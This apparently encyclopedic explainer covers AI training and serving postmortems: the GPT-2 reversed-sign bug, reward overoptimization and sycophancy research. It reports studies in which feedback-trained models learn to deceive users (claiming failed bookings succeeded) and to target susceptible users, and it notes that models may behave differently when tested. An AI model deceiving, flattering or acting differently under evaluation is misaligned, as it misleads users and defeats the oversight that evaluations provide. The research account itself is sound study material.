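# AI postmortems: how understood changes to training and serving produced behavior nobody expected

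## How a chat model is trained, tested and served

An AI postmortem is a developer's written account of an incident with a model that explains what happened, why, how staff found the cause and what the company will change. Software firms have long published such accounts after outages, and AI developers now do the same when a model misbehaves. In many of them, someone at the company made a deliberate change and could say what it did, but the model then behaved in a way that nobody at the company had predicted. In 2019 a code cleanup at OpenAI reversed a sign and produced a language model that wrote sexually explicit text. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, because it had made the model flatter users.

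Readers need some knowledge of the pipeline to follow these accounts. The pipeline is the chain of data, code and settings that trains a model and delivers its answers. Its stages come in roughly the same order at most companies, but the details differ and companies publish only some of them.

### From raw text to scored answers

In pretraining, the first stage, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A pretrained network can continue almost any text plausibly, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question helpfully.

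Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces some of that tendency by training the network to imitate example answers. People or existing models write these examples, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's longer postmortem on the GPT-4o update. The examples can vary widely, and those described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) include mathematics, software engineering, tool use, creative writing, role-playing and safety.

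Training by imitation requires people to write good answers, but recognizing a good answer is often easier than writing one. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second network that learns from human judgments to score answers in place of people. Ziegler and colleagues showed paid labelers four continuations of the same text and asked them to pick the best. They then trained the reward model to score the chosen continuation above the other three. The judgments were noisy, and on one task two labelers picked the same continuation only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A reward model also learns the labelers' working habits. For summaries, the researchers told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but gave them no instruction to penalize copying. The model trained on their choices copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarizing Reddit posts and 98% of the time when summarizing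 news articles.

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the scores to train the model. The model generates an answer to a prompt, which researchers call a rollout, and a scoring system rates it. An update to the parameters then makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Researchers call the model at this stage a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Any score used in RL is a reward signal, and it need not come from a reward model. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), on a recent open model, describes using automatic checks where a task allows them, such as whether an answer follows a strict format, and a reward model for the rest. OpenAI rates answers for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behavior and whether users like them. It says that the choice of signals and their relative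 weights shape the final model, and that each signal "has its quirks".

### What RL maximizes

Training on the score alone goes wrong quickly. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded GPT-2 for positive sentiment and nothing else, it produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the scoring model rated 99.97% positive. A reward model gives sensible scores only to text somewhat like the text it learned from. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as, so that training maximizes the average of

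R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer and r(x,y) is the answer's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives that answer to that prompt, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The logarithm of their ratio is positive when RL has made the answer more likely than at the start. β is a positive number that sets how heavily such a change is penalized. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the deduction is called the KL penalty.

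The objective has an exact best solution:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to one. The formula is often written without it as π ∝ ρ·exp(r/β), where ∝ means "proportional to". Substituting π* into the objective shows that the average of R under any policy π equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the starting model as a prior belief about what to write and exp(r/β) as the evidence that updates it. A high enough score can make a rare answer common, but an answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero probability.

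β controls how strongly the optimum favors higher-scoring answers. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 0.1, the better one is exp(0.1/β) times as likely as the other at the optimum. That is a factor of 2.7 for β = 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used to summarize news articles, and 28 for β = 0.03, their setting for Reddit posts. For β = 0.001, which *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes as a common value, the factor exceeds 10^43. Only the quotient r/β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

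A modest change in β can also switch which answer the optimum favors. GX-Chen and colleagues give a toy case with two answers. The first has a score of 0.75 and a starting probability of about 1.7%, and the second has a score of 1.0 and a starting probability of about 0.26%. With β at 0.15, the optimum favors the first by about 1.3 to 1. At 0.10 it favors the second by 1.8 to 1, and at 0.01 by about ten billion to one.

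Training pushes the policy toward these odds but stops well short of them. Ziegler and colleagues measured a significant gap from the optimum after two million rollouts. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the algorithms used in practice maximize approximations of the objective. The formula is still the best guide to which way a change of score or setting will push the policy.

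### Several reward signals at once

With several signals, the score becomes a weighted sum, r = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ, and the optimum becomes the starting model multiplied by a factor of exp(wᵢrᵢ/β) for each signal. A new signal with a small weight can therefore have a large effect. When the older signals score two answers almost equally, the new signal determines which one the policy is more likely to give, and a small β magnifies this effect.

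Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of a chat model that differed only in how much weight training gave to a reward model's estimate of the chance that a user would put a heart emoji on the reply. That weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while all three versions had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Each reward model scored its own set of prompts, so the weights set each signal's share of the training, not its share of a single reply's score. Among real users, hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3, while the helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8%, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every reply.

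The weight assigned to a reward can also differ from its actual effect on training. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, generates a group of answers to each prompt, adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer fails both and the other passes one, the training signals are −0.71 and +0.71. If the other answer passes both, the signals are the same, so the second pass has no effect. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports a related problem: when rewards are added at their original scales, the one that varies more dominates the result.

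Adding a signal can therefore weaken an old one even if the old one's weight is unchanged. If the new signal has the same weight and spread as the old one and is uncorrelated with it, dividing by the larger standard deviation leaves the old signal with about 71% of its former influence. Raising the old signal's weight may not restore the intended balance. Liu and colleagues found that a model often concentrates on whichever reward is easiest to earn, regardless of the weights.

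### Serving

Training ends with a fixed set of parameters, but several choices still stand between them and the text on a user's screen.

The network outputs a probability for each possible next token. Serving software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, a token that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely; at 1, nothing changes. A fault in this step can change the answers even when the model is the same one that passed the tests.

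Developers also add text to the model's input that the user usually does not see. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* lists the available tools in the system prompt, and it switches off the model's step-by-step reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block into the input. Developers can edit the system prompt without retraining the model, so they can also use it for quick fixes, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

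A large service runs many copies of a model on many machines, sometimes with different kinds of chips and different software, and a router sends each request to one of the copies. In some products, the router also chooses between models. Two people who type the same question may therefore get answers from different code, and a fault in one group of machines affects only the users whose requests go there.

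### Four checks before release

OpenAI often tests many small training adjustments separately, then combines them in one updated model and evaluates that model for launch. In May 2025 it listed four kinds of checks for this evaluation.

Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of prompts and score the answers, for instance on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. They are easy to repeat and good at showing that a skill has declined, if someone has written a test for it. They can also forecast how users will react. Han and colleagues scored ten successive models on the same 10,000 prompts with their heart-predicting reward model, and the scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts among live users. They warn against relying on that score alone, since it mainly captures positive tone. A newer problem is that some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently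 in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for a report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

In expert spot checks, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talk with the model at length. They can notice something that no metric measures. Meta's researchers, for example, discovered the goodbyes by reading replies. But one person can read only a few conversations. If 2.8% of replies contain a "bye", a tester who reads fifty unrelated replies has roughly a one in four chance of seeing none. It is also hard to weigh a tester's impression that something is off against a table of good results.

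OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. In 2025 they mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user and the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested its most capable models for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and put them through red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model fail. It had some measures of hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. A model that harms well-meaning users by being too agreeable could pass all of these checks.

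Small A/B tests come last. Some users get the new model, others keep the old one, and the company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A/B testing is the only check on the list that measures what ordinary users do, but it shows what they like in the short run. The Meta model trained most strongly to earn heart reactions won its A/B test even though it said goodbye too often. Rare signals also need very large samples. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so even with a million prompts for each version, the 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% gain in hearts ran from under 1% to almost 19%.

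### Three kinds of knowledge

"The developers understood the system" can mean several things, and Meta's experiment is a convenient case for separating them.

Developers may know what a component does. Han and colleagues knew that their model for predicting users' heart reactions gave justified refusals lower scores, because users seldom give a refusal a heart. They left this bias in place and relied on the safety signal to counter it.

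Developers may know what objective the components define together, which requires knowing the weights, the scales of the scores, β and the starting model. Meta's team understood this fairly well. They expected that putting more weight on hearts would somewhat reduce helpfulness and safety, and it did.

Knowing that objective is not enough to predict what behavior a model will learn from it. The optimum assigns a probability to every possible answer, and nobody can inspect them all; even the 24-token continuations in the GPT-2 experiments allow more than 10^112 combinations. The objective also does not determine the outcome of a particular run. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the starting model. The goodbyes at Meta came from the training data, where messages with "bye" were twice as likely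 as the average message to have received a heart. To find that out beforehand, someone would have had to suspect goodbyes in particular.

Here, a change counts as understood if the developer made it deliberately and could state its intended effect on the part of the pipeline it changed. Examples include a new reward signal and a faster way of choosing tokens. A code cleanup with a hidden bug is a borderline case, because the engineers knew the formula and the purpose of the cleanup but not that the new code departed from the formula. Behavior counts as unforeseen if there is no evidence that the developer predicted it for that release. General awareness of a risk is not enough; a company can know that approval ratings tend to favor flattery without predicting that a particular update will make its model flatter users. Most of the evidence of what a developer expected comes from the developer,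 after the fact. A better test or a more careful calculation might still have given warning of unforeseen behavior.

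## 2019: A reversed sign in OpenAI's GPT-2 training

Ziegler and colleagues mostly report success with GPT-2. A few thousand human judgments were enough to change how the model wrote. Near the end of their paper, they briefly describe a run that went badly wrong. The team had refactored its code, which means rewriting it more cleanly without changing what it does, but the new version contained a reversed sign. The model trained while the team slept, and by the end it continued every excerpt with sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt.

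This was a research run, and the model never became a product. The fine-tuned models that the team published with its code were smaller, with 124 million parameters. OpenAI's blog post on the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), repeats the account almost word for word. Both versions come from the people who made the mistake, and neither includes the faulty code.

### The sentiment task

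The description of the bug mentions "negative sentiment", which places the bug in the simplest of the human-feedback experiments. Before the RL stage, the team trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to imitate BookCorpus, a large collection of books. The starting model therefore wrote fluent fiction with no particular mood. It received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and wrote 24 more.

Labelers working for Scale AI, a data-labeling company, read each excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. In one published example, three people walk up to the counter of a police station where a constable is studying papers. The starting model's continuations included a polite request to speak to the officer. In one of the trained model's continuations, the constable stands up and smiles, "obviously pleased to see them". Labelers preferred the continuations of a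 model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the starting model's 88% of the time.

Labelers also had to treat any continuation with sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative and not choose it, even if its attitude was positive. The team presumably wanted this rule because, in a romantic scene, the most explicit of the four continuations may well be the happiest.

A labeler who can only pick a winner has no way to express "strongly negative" except by always picking something else. The reward model turned these refusals into a low score. It learned scores under which the chance that a labeler picks continuation i is

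exp(rᵢ) / ( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄) )

If three harmless continuations each score 0 and an explicit one scores −3, the formula gives the explicit one a 1.6% chance of being picked. A continuation that labelers almost never pick must therefore get a score far below the others. Explicit text was probably also the clearest case in the data. Labelers often disagreed about which of four ordinary sentences was the happiest, but they had a flat rule about sex that took little judgment to apply.

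### Two reversed signs

Training was supposed to maximize the average of R = r − β log(π/ρ), the score r minus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model ρ. Ziegler and colleagues write that flipping the reward "would usually produce incoherent text", but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty.

This account is puzzling if taken literally. If only the score r changes sign, the penalty still holds the model close to ordinary language, and the text should stay coherent. If the penalty changes sign too, the model is rewarded for moving away from ordinary language, and the text should become incoherent. Yet the model's text stayed coherent. The account makes sense if "the reward" means the whole of R, including the penalty, and the KL term then changed sign a second time, restoring the penalty. This is an interpretation of one short sentence, but it fits the reported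 result.

Start with the whole of R reversed:

−R = −r + β log(π/ρ)

The model is now rewarded for text the starting model would almost never write. The best policy under this objective always produces the single continuation y with the highest value of −r(y) − β log ρ(y). There are more than 10^112 possible continuations, so at least one must have a starting probability below one in 10^112. With β at 0.5, the second term gives that continuation about 130 points. The reward model's scores for ordinary text are within a few points of zero, because the team scaled them to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's output. The bonus for improbability therefore far outweighs the reward model's score, and the optimum is a string of unrelated tokens.

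Now reverse the KL term once more:

−r − β log(π/ρ)

The penalty again works as intended, and only the score has the wrong sign. The optimum is proportional to ρ·exp(−r/β), which favors text that the starting model could plausibly have written and that the labelers would have liked least.

An invented example shows how far this can move a model. An excerpt has a happy continuation with a starting probability of 0.60 and a score of 1, a neutral one with 0.39 and a score of 0, and an explicit one with 0.01 and a score of −3. β is 0.5. The example also includes a string of gibberish, to show the effect of the other sign errors. Its score is 0, and its starting probability is 10^−50, too small to noticeably change the other three.

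| Objective | Happy | Neutral | Explicit | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before RL | 60% | 39% | 1% | about 0 |
| r − β log(π/ρ), as intended | 92% | 8% | 0.0005% | about 0 |
| −r + β log(π/ρ), everything reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| r + β log(π/ρ), only the KL term reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| −r − β log(π/ρ), only the score reversed | 2% | 9% | 90% | about 0 |

Correct training makes the explicit continuation about two thousand times rarer. With the score reversed, training raises its share from 1% to 90%. The gibberish dominates two rows of the table because it gets 58 points for being improbable, which no score in the example can outweigh.

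The real model went further than 90% and produced nothing else. The paper's settings allowed a shift that large. During the published sentiment runs, the team continually adjusted β to keep the KL divergence near 10 nats (units based on natural logarithms). A model that produces only one kind of text must have a KL divergence of at least log(1/p) from the starting model, where p is the share of the starting model's output that was already of that kind. Ten nats are therefore enough for any kind of text that the starting model produced at least once in about 22,000 continuations. A model trained on books surely wrote sex scenes more often than that. One excerpt in the paper's appendix has a woman kneeling behind a man with her hand on his bare back.

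### Why the safeguards made it worse

The team had two protections against bad output, and both worked. The KL penalty kept the faulty run's output in the range where the reward model's scores were reliable, so people would have objected to the lowest-scoring text. Without the penalty, the team would probably have found a page of repeated adverbs in the morning and looked for the bug.

The other protection was the rule about explicit content. If the labelers had judged only mood, the lowest-rated text would presumably have been miserable or violent, and reversed training would have produced gloomy fiction. Because of the rule, the reward model had learned to recognize explicit text and score it very low. Once the sign was reversed, the same learned distinction steered training toward explicit text.

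Fresh labels may have made the problem worse. In some experiments, the team used what it called online data collection, gathering judgments while the model trained and retraining the reward model 19 times along the way. The team does not say whether the faulty run worked like this, but it does say that a labeler could have stopped the run, so labelers were probably seeing its output. If so, each honest rejection of an explicit continuation would have trained the reward model to score such text lower, and the reversed objective would have pushed the language model further toward producing it. When all four options were explicit, choosing the least offensive one would have trained the reward model to score the other three lower.

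The quantities an engineer would usually check might also have looked normal. Reversing the sign of the scores doesn't change their spread, and their average on the starting model's text is still 0. The mechanism that adjusted β raised it when the model had moved too far and lowered it when the model had not moved far enough, and this would have kept working if the penalty had the right sign. If all of R had been reversed, the failure would have been hard to miss. More distance would have raised β, and a higher β would have rewarded more distance, so β could have grown by up to 2% at each adjustment, or about sevenfold after a hundred adjustments.

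According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, part of a textbook on training models from human feedback, developers have since gone back to a small fixed β, and many recipes for training models to reason have no KL term at all. Without that term, a run with a reversed score would have less to keep its text coherent, so it should be more likely to end in obvious nonsense. This is only a small advantage, because the penalty also protects runs whose score is correct.

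### The night shift

Ziegler and colleagues discovered the problem only after training had finished. As a remedy, they suggest a mechanism like the Andon cord on Toyota's assembly lines, which any worker who sees a defect can pull to call for help and, if necessary, stop the line. A similar mechanism would have let any labeler stop the training process.

The idea suits this failure because the labelers were awake while the authors slept, and they knew the rule that the model was breaking. OpenAI says a label usually came back about 30 minutes after the sample was generated, so in an online run the labelers would have seen the trend that night. But freelancers who are paid to pick the best of four texts have been told to expect some offensive ones, and each of them sees only a small part of the output. Someone has to tell them that a whole screen of explicit text means a broken system rather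 than a bad batch, and that they won't lose their jobs for stopping an expensive run.

A program could also have stopped the run, with no one awake except the labelers. In its online experiments, the team regularly showed labelers two continuations from the starting model alongside two from the model in training, to estimate how often the new model won. A correct run should push that win rate well above one half, and the faulty run would have pushed it toward zero. If the two models were equally good, twenty losses in a row would happen about once in a million times, so the program could have used that as its condition for stopping.

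OpenAI could have run an even quicker check before training. At the first step, the model in training is identical to the starting model, so the KL term is zero and R should equal the score. Given a cheerful sentence and an explicit one, the code should therefore return a higher R for the cheerful one. This test would have caught the reversed score in seconds, but not the reversed KL term, which has no effect until the model starts to change.

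Such tests are easy to recommend in hindsight, but the authors explain elsewhere in the paper why their system was hard to inspect. Online data collection combined labeling, reward model training and RL into one interlocking process, and a bug in any of the three could break all of it. They could not easily work on one part at a time. To find a fault, they often switched to an offline run, for instance by training the reward model alone, then fixed the problem and switched back until the next one appeared. They often noticed declines in label quality only after a run was complete, sometimes well after.

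They planned to collect labels in batches instead. They would gather judgments on the current model's output, train the reward model, freeze it, and run RL against it before collecting more. They proposed this to make the software simpler and faults easier to locate. It would also have helped on the night of the bug, because each new batch is a natural point for a person to read what the model is writing.

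### Summaries that copied

The paper's other surprise was that the summarizers mostly copied whole sentences, which was not caused by a bug. The team trained them on 60,000 human judgments, and nothing in the code rewarded copying. The labelers' instructions for Reddit posts defined a bad summary as one with information that was not in the text, and a copied sentence cannot add such information.

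Labelers preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, an excellent result by the team's main measure. Ziegler and colleagues call this worrisome. Some of the human summaries were weak, such as one Reddit user's summary of a long post about a favorite singer, "Emma music gud yes very love magic". But labelers also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human summary for 97% of the posts and 89% of the articles, and they liked those three sentences slightly better than the trained model's output. Ziegler and colleagues disagreed with the labelers and thought the human summaries were accurate and conveyed the overall message better.

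OpenAI's team offers two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The starting model sometimes copied, its copied summaries were true, and training reinforced the copying. This explains why the models copied, but not why labelers had a low opinion of human summaries. The team attributes that to working conditions. Labelers want to finish quickly, and checking whether a sentence appears in the source takes much less time than judging whether a paraphrase is fair. OpenAI describes the shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it". The team had quality checks on the labelers but did not catch the shortcut, and it blames this failure on the speed that online data collection demanded.

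Copying helped keep the summaries accurate. When the authors checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves, they found that the copying models had made only true statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. The untrained GPT-2 did so in only 6 of 30 for each dataset. The copying was also selective. The news model began its summary with the first three words of the article 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:".

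The team repeated the RL on a model that had first learned to imitate human summaries, and whole-sentence copying dropped from 71% to 6% for Reddit posts and from 98% to 30% for news. Accuracy also dropped, to 11 of 30 summaries for Reddit and 20 of 30 for news, because this model paraphrased badly and often swapped names. How much a model copied therefore depended on what it already tended to write when the RL began, as well as on the labelers' taste for copying. Someone who had read only the instructions and the reward code could not have predicted it.

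A cord that let labelers stop training would not have helped in the summarization runs, because the labelers were getting what they preferred and every comparison favored the new model over the old one. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" warns that when the same workforce trains a model and then grades it, a good grade shows that the model has learned to satisfy that workforce. The fault in these runs lay in what the labels measured, which is much harder to find by reading a program than the coding error in the sentiment run, where the labels were right.

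### Would a sign error matter in a more advanced system?

The reversed sign became a favorite example among people who worry about advanced AI, partly because it is funny and partly because one of them had already described the danger. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) considered an AI with an exact representation, V, of what people value. A very small change could make a system that maximizes V maximize −V instead, and so pursue the worst outcome people can imagine. He called such an outcome, a fate worse than extinction, a "hyperexistential" catastrophe. In his view, telling a system which outcomes to avoid brings it closer to a system that seeks them out.

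Some people see little danger in this. They argue that a sign error is about the most familiar mistake in programming, and that most such errors simply break the program. They also argue that a system that does the opposite of what its makers want is noticed early, while it is still weak enough to switch off. They doubt that GPT-2 is much of a precedent, because its output was nowhere near the worst imaginable and the only harm was that labelers had to read unpleasant text. If a bug ever does cause a catastrophe, they expect it to be a subtle one that nobody thought to look for.

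The other side points out that a capable team at a leading laboratory made this familiar mistake, and nothing stopped the run before its scheduled end. Computing time is expensive, so training continues overnight. Complicated systems fail because each of their safeguards fails some of the time. A sign can also change after release. If a product keeps learning from its users, and a programmer reverses the meaning of a yes-or-no database field without updating everything that reads it, the product starts to learn the opposite of what it should.

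The GPT-2 case counts against the claim that a sign error must produce a broken program, since this one produced fluent text. It also weakens the argument that a reversed system would still be incompetent when the error appeared. That argument holds for a system that learns everything from the reversed objective, but GPT-2 had learned to write during pretraining, before the faulty reward was switched on. Chat models still acquire most of their abilities before this kind of reward training. On the other hand, the researchers recognized the failure as soon as they looked, and they lost only one run. The delay was harmless because the model could only write text for labelers. A delay of one night could matter a great deal for a system that can act in the world while it trains, and the two sides disagree mainly about this risk.

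One case is not enough to estimate how often such bugs occur, but the authors' remark that a flipped reward "usually" gives incoherent text suggests that they are common and that most go unreported. Sign errors are easy to miss. The paper itself prints the formula for the reward model's loss without its minus sign, so minimizing it as printed would teach the model to give the lowest scores to the text labelers preferred. The working code cannot have had this error, or labelers would not have preferred the results. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (PPO is the RL algorithm that the team used) reports a later reconstruction of the sentiment and descriptiveness training, with learning curves nearly identical to those from OpenAI's released code.

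One remedy Yudkowsky considered is to add a decoy term, W, to the system's goals. W treats some trivial event, such as a particular string of characters being written on a piece of paper, as the worst thing that can happen. If the sign of the total flips, the system fills the world with pieces of paper, which is no worse than other ways of destroying it. Yudkowsky noted that a system able to revise its own goals would have reason to delete such an arbitrary term. The GPT-2 bug points to a second flaw, which is that the decoy offers no protection if the rest of the goals change sign and W does not. On the reading given above, the GPT-2 bug was a partial flip of this kind, because the score changed sign while the KL term ended up with its original sign.

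To avoid this difficulty, he would prefer that the designers of an early system not give it a full description of human values, and especially not of the things people consider worse than death. If people label examples for it, they should label death and everything worse simply as "bad". Because the system could not then tell those worse outcomes apart from ordinary failure, no combination of flipped signs could make it single them out.

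Following that advice would have had a drawback for GPT-2. The labelers' rule already grouped explicit text with "otherwise offensive" text, and the reversed training still produced the explicit kind. Dropping the rule would have removed that target, but then correct training could also have produced explicit text, because labelers asked only for the happiest continuation might sometimes have picked a sex scene.

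## 2022 to 2024: What was known about training on approval, and the first product incidents

In the five years after the copying summarizers of 2019, researchers studied similar failures, in which the code was correct but the score rewarded the wrong behavior. By early 2025, an engineer who wanted to add users' ratings to a chatbot's rewards could read a good deal about what might go wrong.

### Scores that rise while answers get worse

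Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quickly this happens to a reward model. They needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against each of these proxies while the gold model graded the results.

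The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Under RL, it followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, whose gold score is set to zero. The researchers fitted the constants α and β to their runs, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). It returns to zero when d is e times as large, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak, and beyond that the model has a lower gold score than it did before RL.

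A second formula, R(d) = d(α − βd), fitted best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the result at 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data for the proxy also helped, but the researchers found no clean rule for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out this gap.

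Developers usually guard against this problem with a KL penalty, but at any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. The penalty worked like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the finding to methods that learn directly from people's choices, with no separate reward model. The same curve fitted well when GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold score, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

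The experiment treated the gold model as right by definition, so the only fault it could study was a proxy that imitated the gold model badly. Real people may also choose answers that are bad for them, and a perfect copy of their preferences would still reward those answers. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work.

### Raters who prefer agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this fault in human judgments. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

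To see whether human feedback contributed, the team took 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train reward models. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model that predicted people's choices from these features was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the chance that people preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also counted in an answer's favor.

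The team then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and scored possible replies with the reward model behind Claude 2. A persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception scored higher than a plain correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. The comparison with plain corrections favored the endorsements, because the researchers had selected each endorsement from 4,096 attempts with the help of a reward model, while the plain corrections gave no details. The 95% therefore shows how often very polished flattery can outscore a plain correction, and ordinary flattery would probably do worse. Crowd workers, who were not allowed to look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less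 reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

None of this settled what training on such a reward model would do. One of the team's tests measured how often an assistant repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem. Best-of-n sampling with Claude 2's reward model made this behavior less common, but Claude 2's RL training made it more common. The two procedures used the same reward model but different starting models, prompts and algorithms. Sharma and colleagues left the interaction between reward model and algorithm to future work. More than two years later, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) still described it as often unclear whether the learned reward, the algorithm or their interaction causes sycophancy to increase.

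Later research has also weakened the case that training on human preferences causes sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on three sycophancy benchmarks, using the versions their developers saved after each stage of training. After SFT and before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, the largest increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from a later RL stage whose rewards were based on automatic checks of the answers.

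Human preferences may still have had an indirect influence, because larger models trained on preferences wrote a sizable part of the SFT data. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence, and they caution that their results may not apply to larger models. Evidence about pretraining is also mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early study found sycophancy in pretrained models, but that the finding did not replicate on OpenAI's models.

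*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines three human preference datasets, including the one that Sharma and colleagues used. On average, people preferred somewhat more validating answers, but ties were common, and the preference was often strongest where the user deserved agreement. These results support a weaker form of the 2023 claim, in which training on approval can add to sycophancy, but the amount depends on the data and on how the model already behaves when that training begins.

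### Users who are easy to please

Unlike paid raters, who judge answers written for someone else, users who click thumbs up are judging answers written for them, often by a model that already knows something about them. Companies had reason to want these clicks, which are free and measure customer satisfaction. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what models might learn from this kind of feedback.

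The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model that Meta had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the chat model on these ratings, then repeated the process with new conversations. They did this in four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky actions and political questions.

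Harmful behavior appeared within a few cycles. In the therapy setting, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement. In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, and users disliked hearing about it. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible and gave each user a short background description. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the susceptible users and behaved properly with the others. The descriptions only had to distinguish the two groups and did not need to call anyone gullible.

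Even 2% of users can be enough for a model to learn targeting, because in RL the best answer to one prompt does not depend on the rewards for other prompts. If a prompt reveals that a user is easy to please, the model can treat that user differently without lowering its score with everyone else. If nothing distinguishes the users, they all have to get the same kind of answer, and the 98% will normally outweigh the 2%. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) accordingly stresses that the targeting arose when users' traits were visible. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has plenty of cues to those traits.

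Tests that average over users also fail to detect targeting. Williams and colleagues ran two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a toxicity test on their trained models, and the scores often did not change. When only 2% of the users had been susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's.

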